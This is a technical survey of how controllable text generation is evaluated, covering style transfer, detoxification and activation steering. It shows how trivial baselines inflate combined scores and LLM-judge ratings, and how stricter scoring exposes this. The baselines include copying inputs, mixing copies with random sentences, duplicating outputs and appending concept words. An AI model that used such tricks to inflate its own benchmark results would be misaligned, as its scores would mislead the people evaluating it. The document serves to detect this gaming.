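Copying the input unchanged scores well on overlap and fluency but poorly on the target attribute. *Style Transformer* (2019) includes this baseline in a comparison on Yelp reviews, where a fastText classifier classified only 3.8 percent of the copies as having the target sentiment. But the copies had a BLEU score of 23 when compared with human rewrites, while three of the systems scored between 9.7 and 13.7. The copies also had a lower perplexity, 41 compared with 60 to 117 for those three systems, because people wrote the input sentences.

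*The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (2019) concludes from results like these that either earlier systems were no better than copying, or BLEU alone is not a good measure of style transfer. The second is very likely at least part of the explanation. A good rewrite of a short review changes only a few words, so the unchanged review already shares most of its words with the rewrite.

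Work on detoxification (rewriting an abusive message politely) now routinely includes trivial baselines. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes the baselines that the organisers of a shared task in 15 languages supplied to every team. "Duplicate" returns the toxic message unchanged, and "Delete" removes every word that appears on a list of toxic terms. *SynthDetoxM* (2025) uses the same two and notes that Duplicate's similarity to the input is 100 percent by definition.

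Delete is the harder baseline to beat. It turns "this damn bus is late again" into "this bus is late again", which is a good answer, but it also turns "the driver is an idiot" into the fragment "the driver is an". A system that can't beat Delete has learned little more than a word list, but a high score for Delete may also mean that many test messages are easy.

### A system that copies or retrieves

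Each baseline so far fails badly on at least one measure, so an evaluator who reads the whole table will notice. But many readers look for a single combined score, which can hide the failure depending on how it is calculated.

All 23 papers that Krishna and colleagues surveyed measured accuracy with an automatic classifier, and 14 of them used a small one-layer network. Fifteen measured similarity by word overlap, mostly with BLEU. Only five combined their measures into an overall score. Three of those five combined them sentence by sentence, but only with human ratings, so none of the 23 papers combined automatic scores that way. The alternative was to average each measure over the whole test set and then combine the averages.

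To show the danger, Krishna and colleagues built a system that does no style transfer at all. With probability p it copies its input, and otherwise it returns a random sentence from the target style. They tuned p on validation data, as a developer would tune any other setting, and got 0.4 for formality and 0.5 for a task of translating between Shakespeare's English and modern English. Their overall score was the geometric mean of three averages:

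GM = (accuracy · similarity · fluency)^(1/3)

Accuracy is the share of outputs that a RoBERTa classifier assigns to the target style. Similarity compares the meaning of each output with that of a rewrite by a person, and fluency is the share of outputs that an acceptability classifier accepts. On formality, the copy-or-retrieve system averaged 58.9, 38.9 and 89.1, so its score was

(58.9 · 38.9 · 89.1)^(1/3) = 204,147^(1/3) = 58.9

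The published systems UNMT and DLSM scored 58.7 and 58.5. They were far more accurate than the trivial system, at 78.5 and 78.0 percent, and somewhat better on similarity, but much less fluent. On the Shakespeare data, the trivial system scored 51.6, above UNMT's 50.8 but below DLSM's 53.5.

These gaps are too small to rank the systems. Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019), in *Style Transfer for Texts*, retrained several sentiment-transfer systems from scratch and found that accuracy could change by up to 5 points between runs, and BLEU by up to 8. The copy-or-retrieve system therefore tied with the published ones, and even a tie undermines the score as a measure of style transfer.

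The trick depends on the mixture. Copying alone has a geometric mean of 33.3, because its accuracy is only 5.2 percent. Retrieval alone would score about 46, judging from the mixture's averages. Copies made up 40 percent of the mixture's outputs and had a similarity of 80.1, so the random sentences must have had a similarity of about 11. Mixing the two makes every average respectable, although almost no single output has both the right style and the right meaning.

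### Why the order of averaging matters

Two invented requests show the same thing on a smaller scale. Both ask for a formal version of an informal message, and each measure is either 0 or 1.

| System | Input | Output | Accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | u coming tonight? | u coming tonight? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | thx 4 the ride | The library closes at noon. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
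| B | u coming tonight? | Are you coming tonight? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | thx 4 the ride | no way dude | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both systems average 0.5 for accuracy, 0.5 for similarity and 1 for fluency, so both have a geometric mean of 0.25^(1/3), or 0.63. But system B rewrote one of its two sentences successfully, and system A rewrote neither successfully. Multiplying the three scores for each sentence before averaging gives B a score of 0.5 and A a score of 0.

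Krishna and colleagues propose exactly this. For a test set X of |X| sentences, their score is

J = (1/|X|) · Σ accuracy(x) · similarity(x) · fluency(x)

where accuracy and fluency are 0 or 1 for each sentence. An output in the wrong style, or one that the acceptability classifier rejects, therefore earns nothing, however good it is otherwise. On formality, the copy-or-retrieve system fell to 7.3, while UNMT scored 20.0 and DLSM 18.6.

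Part of the drop from 58.9 to 7.3 has nothing to do with the order of averaging, because J also leaves out the cube root. Multiplying the three averages without taking a root separates the two changes:

| System | Geometric mean of averages | Product of averages | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or retrieve | 58.9 | 20.4 | 7.3 |
| UNMT | 58.7 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| DLSM | 58.5 | 20.0 | 18.6 |
| Rewrites by people | 94.2 | 83.7 | 83.8 |

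The published systems and the human rewrites score nearly the same in the last two columns. The trivial system's score drops by almost two thirds, because it scores well for accuracy on some sentences and for similarity on others. An evaluator can run this comparison on any system. If J is far below the product of the averages, the system is probably doing different parts of the task on different inputs.

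The result still holds when BLEU is the similarity measure. On formality, the trivial system had a geometric mean of 44.4, ahead of UNMT's 39.7 and DLSM's 42.6, but its J was 2.4, against 11.7 for UNMT and 9.5 for DLSM. The order of averaging also changed which of the two published systems came first.

Human ratings support the stricter score. Krishna and colleagues had people compare 150 outputs from each system with their inputs, then counted the outputs that were grammatical paraphrases and also passed the style classifier. On formality, 7.3 percent of UNMT's outputs and 10.0 percent of DLSM's met this standard, compared with 41.3 percent for their own system, which paraphrases the input and then rewrites the paraphrase in the target style. Their system's J of 45.5 was more than twice as high as the other two systems' scores, while its geometric mean of 76.3 was only about a third higher.

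Detoxification researchers have adopted the idea. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) computes its joint metric by multiplying style accuracy, similarity and fluency for each sample, then averaging the products. Three years after the survey by Krishna and colleagues, *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2023) still found evaluation inconsistent in the field more broadly, with few automated metrics checked against human judgments.

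### Finding the floor of a combined score

A trivial system rarely scores zero, even on J. Copying scored 4.2 on formality because the classifier already assigned about one input in twenty to the target style, and a copy of such an input gets nearly full credit. Based on the figures for the mixture, retrieving a random formal sentence every time would score about 9, so UNMT's 20.0 is roughly twice the score of random retrieval. On the Shakespeare data, copying scored 7.2, while random retrieval would score about 1. Evaluators should run several baselines and take the highest score as the floor, because the strongest baseline changes with the data.

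The floor can be much higher for a single measure. *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer* (Pang and Gimpel, 2018) gives an example from a partly trained system that had to make a complaint about a restaurant host positive. It wrote "the food is the best and the food is the". At that stage of training, the system's accuracy was 87 percent, the highest of the three stages shown, and its similarity was 0.65, which looks respectable despite output like this. The similarity measure compared averages of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent word meanings), and these averages tend to be fairly close for any two restaurant reviews.

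Pang and Gimpel dealt with this by building floors into the formula. With PP for perplexity, and [·]₊ meaning that negative values become zero, their combined score is

([100·accuracy − 63]₊ · [100·similarity − 71]₊ · min([97 − PP]₊, [PP + 37]₊))^(1/3)

The four constants were fitted to 300 pairs of outputs in which annotators had chosen the better sentence. The sentence about food now scores zero because its similarity of 65 is below the floor of 71. The perplexity term is highest at 30 and falls on both sides, so unusually predictable text also loses credit, although a perplexity of 1 still earns more than half of the term's maximum. These constants suit only the classifier, word vectors and datasets they came from. A random-sentence baseline is an easier way to find how high a similarity score must be to be meaningful.

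### Duplicates that improve every score

Sentence-level scoring doesn't stop every trick. Tikhonov and colleagues describe one that alters the outputs of a real system. A classifier finds the sentences in each batch that have the wrong style, and a program replaces each one with a copy of another output from the same batch. The program picks the output that shares the most words with the input, out of those that have the right style.

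Tikhonov and colleagues replaced the failures a tenth at a time. In all four architectures they tried, accuracy rose to 100 percent, BLEU against the input stayed within the normal variation between training runs, and BLEU against human rewrites went up.

J would rise as well. An output in the wrong style contributes nothing to J, so replacing it with anything the classifier accepts can only help. Suppose a system gets the style right for 70 percent of its inputs, with an average similarity of 0.5 and perfect fluency, which gives a J of 35. Replacing the other 30 percent of its outputs with fluent duplicates that the classifier accepts and that have a similarity of 0.2 adds 6 points, but the affected users get an answer to someone else's request. Evaluators can detect this immediately by counting duplicate outputs.

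### AxBench's three scores

Benchmarks for steering language models face the same problem in a different form, since the output has to answer an instruction instead of preserving a source text. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues combine the judge's 0-to-2 ratings for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f) with a harmonic mean:

HM = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three ratings is zero, the combined score is zero. Under an ordinary average, an unsteered answer that ignores the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2, would still get 1.33 out of 2.

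Each rating comes from a separate prompt that asks the judge about one quality. The concept prompt asks only whether the concept is clearly incorporated, "without regard for grammar or logical coherence". The instruction prompt asks whether the topic is related and tells the judge to ignore grammar, coherence and informativeness. The fluency prompt excludes relevance and completeness. All three ask for a short explanation before the rating, which Wu and colleagues found worked much better than asking for the number alone.

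When a single prompt covered everything, the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. Without the fluency rating, a model could cheat with fragments that relate to the concept and the instruction but make no sense to people.

A list of words related to the concept can therefore pass the concept judge. One example printed with the benchmark shows something similar. The concept was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", and the instruction asked for an explanation of natural selection. One steering method produced word soup containing "a good time will be people!" and got a concept rating of 1, the same as a fluent answer that compared natural selection to a sculptor at work. The instruction and fluency ratings separated the two, since the word soup got 0 on both and the fluent answer got 2 on both. The harmonic mean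 of the three ratings was 0 for the word soup and 1.5 for the fluent answer.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues warn that the judge in their experiments could be similarly lenient, giving credit for words only weakly related to a concept.

The harmonic mean also has to be taken for each generation before averaging over the dataset. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes this order for AxBench. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) writes its overall score as the harmonic mean of three scores for a whole concept, which suggests that it averages over responses first. If one response gets 0, 2 and 2 and another gets 2, 0 and 2, both have a harmonic mean of zero, so the overall score is zero. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, and a harmonic mean of 1.2. A model could therefore score well above zero by ignoring the concept half the time and the instruction the other half, which is another form of the copy-or-retrieve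 trick.

### What the harmonic mean misses

The harmonic mean weights its three inputs equally, so a response that forces the concept in can score the same as one that expresses it subtly. Suppose a model answers the question properly but adds the concept clumsily, and gets 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency. Its score is 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1), or 1.5. A smoother response that expresses the concept only faintly, with ratings of 1, 2 and 2, also gets 1.5. Most readers would prefer the second response, and for some purposes the first would be useless.

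The outcome depends on how the concept rubric treats awkwardness. AxBench gives a 2 only for natural integration and a 1 to a concept that is "minimally or awkwardly incorporated". A strict judge would therefore penalize the clumsy addition twice, giving scores of 1, 2 and 1 and a harmonic mean of 1.2. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* adapts the prompt but drops "awkwardly" from the middle rating, which instead covers concepts that are not obvious. An awkward but obvious word seems more likely to get a 2 under that version.

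*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) also separates presence from fit. Its guide for human raters places "a passing mention, a single forced word" low on the scale, but a concept brought into an unrelated topic still counts as present. Clumsy insertion is therefore penalised mainly through the fluency rating, on which people and the language-model judge agreed least. Across 296 responses, the rank correlation between them was 0.55 for both the concept and the instruction, but only 0.19 for fluency. The judge gave most responses a 1 for fluency, and people's ratings were 0.33 points higher on average. Correlations tend to be low when most ratings are this similar, even if both sides rate carefully. Still, an otherwise perfect response scores 1.5 overall if its fluency is rated 1, and 2 if its fluency is rated 2.

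Wu and colleagues did not include the obvious baseline for such a benchmark, which is to append a word to the unsteered answer. It would have a good chance of a high score. The ratings are whole numbers, so any response without a zero scores at least 1. Prompting, the best method in AxBench, averaged 0.894 over the four settings, so many of its responses got a zero for something. An unsteered answer normally follows the instruction and reads fluently, so a script that appends a phrase about the Golden Gate Bridge needs only a 1 for the concept to beat that average. This would be harder for some other concepts, such as layout attributes in a user interface.

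Under the instruction prompt, the judge rates only whether a response is on topic and ignores how informative it is. An even simpler baseline could therefore score 2 for the instruction without answering it, by repeating the instruction and adding a sentence about the concept. Evaluators should run both baselines before relying on the benchmark's absolute scores.

Even the prompting method somewhat resembles insertion. Wu and colleagues have a language model write the steering prompt, and they tell it to make sure that responses mention the concept even where it seems out of context. This fairly tests whether a model can follow such a request, but it also means that the highest-scoring method in the comparison uses instructions that accept an out-of-place concept.

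Language-model judges can give high scores to much cruder output than this. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) found that submitting the same response to every prompt, unrelated to the instructions, could earn top-ranked scores on several popular benchmarks.

### Unsteered output as a baseline

Leaving the model alone is a trivial baseline too, and often an informative one. In Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, the benchmark SteerEval rates the same three qualities as AxBench, but from 0 to 4, and combines them with a harmonic mean. Each target comes at three levels of detail. For sentiment, the broadest asks for enthusiasm, the middle one for celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest for the word "hooray". These are the harmonic means for sentiment on Gemma-2 9B, a mid-sized open model:

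| Method | Enthusiasm | Manner of expression | Specific word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.61 | 1.40 | 0.00 |
| PCA | 2.01 | 1.75 | 0.00 |
| DiffMean | 2.92 | 2.68 | 0.08 |
| RePS | 3.21 | 2.53 | 1.64 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.35 | 3.24 | 2.71 |

Each column heading names only one example of its level, but every score is an average over eight targets. PCA, DiffMean and RePS are three ways of finding a steering vector. The unsteered model in the first row already scores 1.61, so steering with PCA, which scores 2.01, added 0.40. Without that row, PCA's score would look like halfway to perfect control of enthusiasm.

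At the narrowest level the floor is zero, because a model hardly ever writes "hooray" unprompted, so any gain is due to the control method. But appending a word would also work best at this level. A script that added "hooray" to the end of each answer would meet the stated target every time. If the judge gave it 4 for the concept, 4 for the instruction and 3 for fluency, its harmonic mean would be 3.6, well above every method in the table. The script wouldn't be gaming the judge, since the target is the word itself. A high score on such a target shows that a method can produce a particular word, so scores for broader targets are better evidence of control over sentiment.

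None of these formulas compares one response with another, so a stock answer can go undetected when prompts are open-ended. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *MAxBench* with concepts that have many members, such as animals or countries. A model steered towards animals could mention a dog every time and get full marks for the concept. They therefore add diversity as a fourth term in the harmonic mean, so outputs that repeat a few animals lower the overall score even if each is fluent and on topic.

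## Comparing methods across control strengths

Each score so far describes a method at one control strength, the setting that determines how strongly it steers text towards the attribute. Almost any method can raise its attribute score by steering more strongly, so a score at one setting is weak evidence that a method is better than others.

Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, show what stronger control can do to generated text. They steered PPLM, the gradient-guided system, towards military topics as it continued the prompt "The potato". At a control weight of 0.03, it wrote about a popular vegetable in Europe. At 0.06, it wrote that the army attacked the potato plant. At 0.09, it called the potato "one of the world's first war weapons" and ended with "it was war war for war". Gu and colleagues measured topic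 control by counting words from a topic list, so the last text would score very well because it uses "war" five times in two sentences.

Testing a method at only one strength can also make it look worse than it is. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports severe trade-offs for one kind of activation steering, but lists testing only one strength as a limitation, because weaker steering might have changed the model's behaviour with less damage.

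### Pushing where the attribute does not fit

PPLM and similar systems combine a language model with a controller, which is usually a classifier. With a control weight λ, they aim for

p(x | s) ∝ p(x) · p(s | x)^λ

Tripling λ cubes the factor by which the controller favours a word. Suppose that this factor multiplies the odds of "war" by 5 at a weight of 0.03, and therefore by 125 at 0.09. The result depends on how plausible the word was to begin with:

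| Original probability of "war" | At weight 0.03 | At weight 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36% | 93% |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 11% |

At the lower weight, "war" appears mostly where it is already plausible under the language model, but at the higher weight it appears about one time in nine even where it hardly fits.

Gu and colleagues attribute the breakdown to the controller pushing at every position, regardless of which words the language model rates as likely there. For example, after "one of the world's first", GPT-2's most likely next words included "vegetables", "crops" and "fruits", but PPLM made "war" the most likely.

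Their remedy adjusts the weight at each position. The simpler version sums the language model's own probabilities for the words on the attribute list, divides the sum by a threshold, and multiplies λ by the result. This makes the push towards the attribute very weak where the model gives attribute words low probability, and stronger where it gives them high probability. At the same weight of 0.09, the generated text called the potato "one of the world's first major crops" and mentioned the British navy a sentence later, at a point where GPT-2 itself gave relatively high probability to words such as "Empire" and "army".

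*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. It compares a model's activations with and without an instruction to show some trait, and finds that the instruction changes them strongly at some tokens and barely at others. A steering method trained to vary its strength across tokens in the same way worked considerably better than steering at constant strength when applied to a single layer, but only slightly better when applied to every layer, so position is only part of the explanation.

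Gu and colleagues tested their remedy on positive sentiment with two difficult openings, "My dog died" and "The food is awful". They ran each system at a series of weights, from zero to the largest one before the text degenerated, and fitted a line to perplexity against positivity. For PPLM, the slope was 136.7, so perplexity rose by about 14 points for every 10 percentage points of positivity gained. With the simpler remedy, the slope was 56.8, or about 6 points for the same gain.

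Averaged over all the weights, the remedy hardly changed positivity (47.6 percent without it, 47.2 percent with it) but lowered perplexity from 40.7 to 28.3. An evaluator who looked only at positivity would have seen no improvement. Repetitive loops can also lower perplexity, but distinct-n did not fall, so extra repetition probably doesn't explain the gain.

### Comparing at equal quality

The numbers on the strength settings themselves are not comparable between methods. One method may break down at 0.09 and another at 200. Evaluators can get around this by comparing methods at equal quality:

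1. Run each method on the same prompts at ten or so strengths, from zero to the point where the text clearly breaks down.
2. Score the outputs at each strength for the attribute and for quality.
3. Plot one point per strength, with the attribute score on one axis and quality on the other, and join each method's points into a curve.
4. Read off each method's attribute score at the same level of quality.

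Suppose method A has an attribute score of 50 and a quality score of 92 at a low control strength, and scores of 90 and 60 at a high one. Method B's highest attribute score is 80, with a quality score of 80. A's highest attribute score is 10 points above B's. But at a quality score of 80, linear interpolation between A's two points gives A an attribute score of 65, which is 15 points below B's.

Heyman and Vandeputte followed this procedure with models steered towards three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Language-model judges scored each response for the trait and for coherence. For every method, the researchers searched for the strengths just above and just below a target coherence, then interpolated between them. One target was 80 out of 100. The other was the average coherence of prompted responses, since prompting has no strength to adjust. These are the trait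 scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Trait score at coherence 80 | Trait score at prompting's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering vector, one layer | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Token-by-token strength, one layer | 83.3 | 60.9 |
| Token-by-token strength, all layers (A-PSR) | 96.8 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | | 71.6 |

At a coherence of 80, the ordinary steering vector appears to beat prompting by 3 points. At the coherence of the prompted text, which was evidently higher than 80, the vector scores less than half as much as prompting, and only A-PSR still beats prompting.

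Because the ranking of methods can depend on the quality level, evaluators should show the whole curve or results for at least two levels. In its tests of emotions and personality traits, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* considers only strengths at which fluency and relevance to the prompt both exceed 85 out of 100, and it repeats the comparison with other cut-offs. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), the attribute score rose with strength for all seven targets, while a combined score for fluency and format fell at high strengths. The paper's plot joins points with a line only where the combined score is above 4.0, so readers can see which high attribute scores came from damaged text.

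On these curves, damage tends to rise slowly at first and then faster. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, for weak steering in a simplified model, the damage to next-word prediction grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength quadruples the damage. In experiments on eleven real models, the damage followed a similar U-shaped curve around zero, then levelled off at very high strengths. They measured damage by how well the steered model predicted a million tokens of ordinary web text. A model can't improve this score by writing loops, though it can improve the perplexity of its own output that way.

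### AxBench's 14 steering factors

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues ran every steering method at 14 strengths, which they call steering factors. For every method, relevance to the instruction fell steadily as the factor rose. The concept score rose and then fell in the earlier layers, but mostly kept rising in the later ones. An evaluator who steered a later layer and looked only at the concept score would therefore pick one of the strongest settings, where relevance is lowest.

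The sweep also allows a comparison that doesn't depend on the choice of factor. At any given level of relevance, ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score of the steering methods. It is a steering vector that Wu and colleagues trained on examples of each concept. But its overall score at the chosen factors averaged 0.543, compared with 0.894 for prompting.

To get a single overall score per method, Wu and colleagues split the ten instructions for each concept in half, picked the factor with the best overall score on one half, and reported its score on the other. Without the split, luck would inflate the result. Suppose that all 14 factors have a true score of 0.5, and that averages over five responses vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 14 averages will be about 0.84, but the winning factor will still average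 0.5 on new instructions.

Luck of this kind would also favour steering over prompting and fine-tuning, which have no factor and so get only one try per instruction. The split removes this advantage, but if the judge gives high scores to some kind of broken text, the factor that produces it will still be chosen on the first half and score well on the second. Five instructions are also few for choosing among 14 factors, so steering may end up with a poor factor and score lower than it could.

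### SteerScope

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026) presents SteerScope, an evaluation suite that uses the sweep to measure a much wider range of damage. It tests 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models, using 15 metrics. One metric measures the concept, and eleven measure side effects on fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other qualities. The other three measure how well a method transfers to other languages and how much it depends on its training data. The main plot shows the concept score against the average of the eleven side-effect scores at each strength.

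No activation-steering method on either model achieved a stronger target effect than prompting without larger side effects. The clearest example is A-PSR, the method by Heyman and Vandeputte that leads the table above. It beat prompting on AxBench's overall score but lost its advantage once the other side effects counted. The losses in relevance and fluency for English prompts on the smaller model show part of the price. All three measures run from 0 to 2, and the changes are relative to the unsteered model:

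| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary steering vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Steering may still be better for some purposes. Prompting gives only one point on the plot, whereas steering can reach stronger effects if users accept the side effects. Some weak steering settings improved a few of the side-effect measures.

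Heyman and Vandeputte's results seem to conflict with SteerScope's, because A-PSR also beat prompting at equal coherence on all three models they tested. But Heyman and Vandeputte, like SteerScope, found a noticeable drop in relevance when they ran A-PSR on AxBench with the smaller Gemma model. The two papers used different targets, different definitions of quality and mostly different models. A comparison at equal coherence ignores any damage that the coherence judge doesn't measure.

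A broad average has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a collapse in one measure. If fluency fell from perfect to zero and the other ten measures stayed the same, SteerScope's average side effect would rise by only 1/11, or about 0.09. For comparison, A-PSR's average side effects were 0.11 and 0.12 on the two models. Evaluators looking for text that games a judge should therefore plot fluency, repetition and relevance separately.

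A strength that is safe for one kind of prompt may be too strong for another. SteerScope fixed one strength per method using English prompts, then tested it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The ordinary steering vector had almost the same effect on the concept as in English, but its loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58 and its loss of relevance from 0.27 to 0.61. Long conversations can cause a similar problem. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* describes choosing strengths on the first reply and keeping them for 20 turns. With an ordinary steering vector, the share of replies that were both fluent and on concept fell from 36 to 10 percent because the model got stuck in loops. With prompting, that share fell from 91 to 71 percent.

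### A better result for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Developers can steer the model by turning up a feature. In AxBench, this method averaged 0.165, far below prompting. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights, averaged 0.615.

In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), sparse autoencoders came close to AxBench's LoRA scores for several groups of concepts on the larger Gemma-2 model, but still fell short of prompting. These results are more modest than the subtitle's claim that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

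The two evaluations differ in several ways:

| | AxBench | *Steering LLMs?* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the concepts | Automatic descriptions of features | Tags that users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites |
| Features tested | A random sample | Up to 50 of the best matches between features and tags per site, after filtering |
| Layers of the larger model | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
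| Intervention | Adds the feature's direction to the activations | Fixes the feature's activation at a set value |
| Choosing the strength | 14 factors, two halves of five instructions | 20 strengths, repeated cross-validation on 20 instructions |

Cross-validation repeats the split many times, so each instruction is sometimes used to choose the strength and sometimes to test it, which makes the estimate steadier. *Steering LLMs?* also describes AxBench as using one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept, so the two papers don't differ on this point.

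The choice of features and labels probably explains most of the improvement. When the same study steered with 100 random features and used their automatic descriptions as labels, the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's. The new labels were also easier targets. Prompting scored higher on them too, perhaps because a tag like "baseball" is simpler than many automatic descriptions. However, the LoRA scores come from AxBench's original concepts, and LoRA might also have done better on the simpler labels. The study therefore shows that well-chosen features can steer much better than random ones, but not that they match LoRA on the same task.

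### Taking the best score over all strengths

Some evaluations run a sweep and then keep only the best result for each prompt. The toy classifier shows the danger. Suppose a method answers the same request at three strengths:

| Strength | Output | Toy score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The soup was hot | 0.50 |
| Medium | The soup was great | 0.82 |
| High | great great great great | 0.998 |

Taking the maximum selects the broken text. The stronger the settings in the sweep, the more such text the judge has to choose from.

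Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, steered models towards 512 concepts, such as a fear of mushrooms or a love of Copenhagen, and asked five questions per concept at a range of steering strengths. GPT-4o scored each answer 1 if it met a test for the concept and 0 if it didn't. For each question, they kept the highest score over all the strengths. They generally set the top of the range where the model began to give incomplete or incoherent answers, so the sweep deliberately included over-steered text. The score had no separate term for fluency.

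The paper reports that the method successfully steers about 95 percent of the concepts on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This figure is the share of questions for which at least one of ten strengths passed, so a concept could get full marks by passing each question at a different strength. A user can't choose strengths this way, because they have to set the strength before seeing the answer.

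Testing more strengths also gives a method more chances to fool the judge. If a bad answer has a 10 percent chance of passing, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 47 percent with six strengths and 65 percent with ten. In the main comparison on this model, the new method had ten strengths and the version it improved on had six. When Davarmanesh and colleagues gave both versions the same range, the older one still averaged about 78 percent and the new one about 95, so the extra tries don't explain the gap. Many of the printed answers are also fluent and clearly match the concept. The improvement is therefore probably real, but the 95 percent is an upper estimate of what a user would get at any one setting.

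Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a safer way to choose a strength. The evaluator first finds the largest strength at which the model doesn't clearly degenerate, for instance by giving nearly all the probability to a few tokens or ignoring the prompt. Among the strengths up to that point, the evaluator picks the one with the highest concept score that also keeps the loss of quality below a fixed limit. Choosing the strength on one set of prompts and reporting the score on another prevents lucky picks, and using the same strength for every prompt prevents tuning it to each question.

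## Finding the words that earn the score

Even at a well-chosen control strength, a high attribute score may depend on just a few words. An evaluator can look for them with four tests:

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare word frequencies | Control makes a word more common | Whether the judge rewards the word |
| Delete the most frequent attribute words and score again | The score depends on those words | Whether the text uses them honestly |
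| Insert a suspect word into neutral text | The word raises the score by itself | Whether the generator exploits this |
| Compare outputs to the same prompt with and without the word | Outputs with the word score higher | Whether the word or something that accompanies it earns the difference |

### Comparing word frequencies

The frequency test needs three sets of text of the same kind: controlled outputs, outputs from the same model without control, and human writing. It has four steps:

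1. Count how often each word occurs per million words in each set, treating forms like "delve" and "delves" as one word.
2. Rank the words by how much more often they occur in the controlled text than in the uncontrolled text.
3. Check whether the top words are also more common than in the human text.
4. Repeat the count on new outputs and keep only the words that are still overused.

Step 3 shows how much of an increase is normal, and step 4 removes words that stand out only by chance. If an evaluator tests 20,000 words at the usual 5 percent significance level, about 1,000 will look overused or underused by chance.

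A simple ratio doesn't work if a word never occurs in one of the sets. *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (2018), a style-transfer paper, avoids this problem when it looks for attribute markers, the words and phrases most typical of one style. The salience of a phrase u for a style v is

s(u, v) = (count of u in texts with style v + λ) / (count of u in all other texts + λ)

With λ set to 1, a word that never occurs in negative reviews has a salience of 41 if it occurs 40 times in positive ones, and 2 if it occurs once. Phrases with a salience above a chosen threshold count as markers. The formula uses raw counts, so the two sets of reviews should be about the same size.

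In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to two versions of a small Llama model, one from before its training on human preferences and one from after, and had each version continue them. They compared the continuations with each other and with the real second halves. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the earlier version's text and 51.4 times in the later version's. The later version used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier one, and 813 of those were also more frequent in its text than in the real second halves.

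"Radar" was one of the 814, rising from 0.6 to 16.4 per million. A few abstracts were about radar, and only the later version kept to the topic. In a set of about two million words, 0.6 per million is one or two occurrences, so the ratio between the two rates is also very unstable. Counting how many outputs contain each word exposes such cases, because "radar" would appear in a few abstracts and "nuanced" in many.

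Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, recommend two such counts: the share of responses that contain the word, and the share in which annotators find at least one use unnecessary or inappropriate. If 60 of 1,000 responses mention goblins and annotators object to at least one mention in 45 of them, the shares are 6 percent and 4.5 percent. Response length affects both counts, since a longer response has more chances to include any word.

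The human text also has to match the genre of the generated text. In *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), 2,000 pieces of creative writing by Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as the human baseline. "Shimmered" was 2,882 times as common. But the baseline for single words was a general word-frequency list, and "shimmered" is more common in stories than in most other writing, so part of that ratio reflects the genre. The baseline for phrases came from human fiction, which makes the ratio of 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs" (with common words removed) better evidence of overuse.

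An overused word may not raise the judge's score. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give an example from natural language inference. In the training data, the odds of the label "contradiction" were ten times higher when the first sentence of a pair contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". Yet neither of the two classifiers they tested depended on this pattern.

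### Deleting the words and scoring again

In the deletion test, an evaluator removes every occurrence of the most frequent attribute words (say, the top 20) from the controlled outputs and runs the judge again. Text that is actually positive also loses points this way, so the evaluator has to remove the same words from positive reviews written by people and compare the two drops in score.

Suppose the share of controlled outputs classified as positive falls from 95 to 55 percent, while the share for human reviews falls from 90 to 75. The drops are 40 and 15 points, and only the 25-point difference between them suggests an unusual dependence on these words. When Liu and colleagues deleted the first word of each Yelp output, the gap between the two versions of their system was about as large, at 31 points.

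The choice of words can bias this comparison. A list drawn from the controlled outputs will match more words there than in human reviews, even if the system isn't gaming the classifier and just has a different vocabulary. Repeating the test with the most frequent attribute words from the human reviews corrects for this. Deleting the same number of random words from each text shows how much of the drop in score comes from damage to the sentences.

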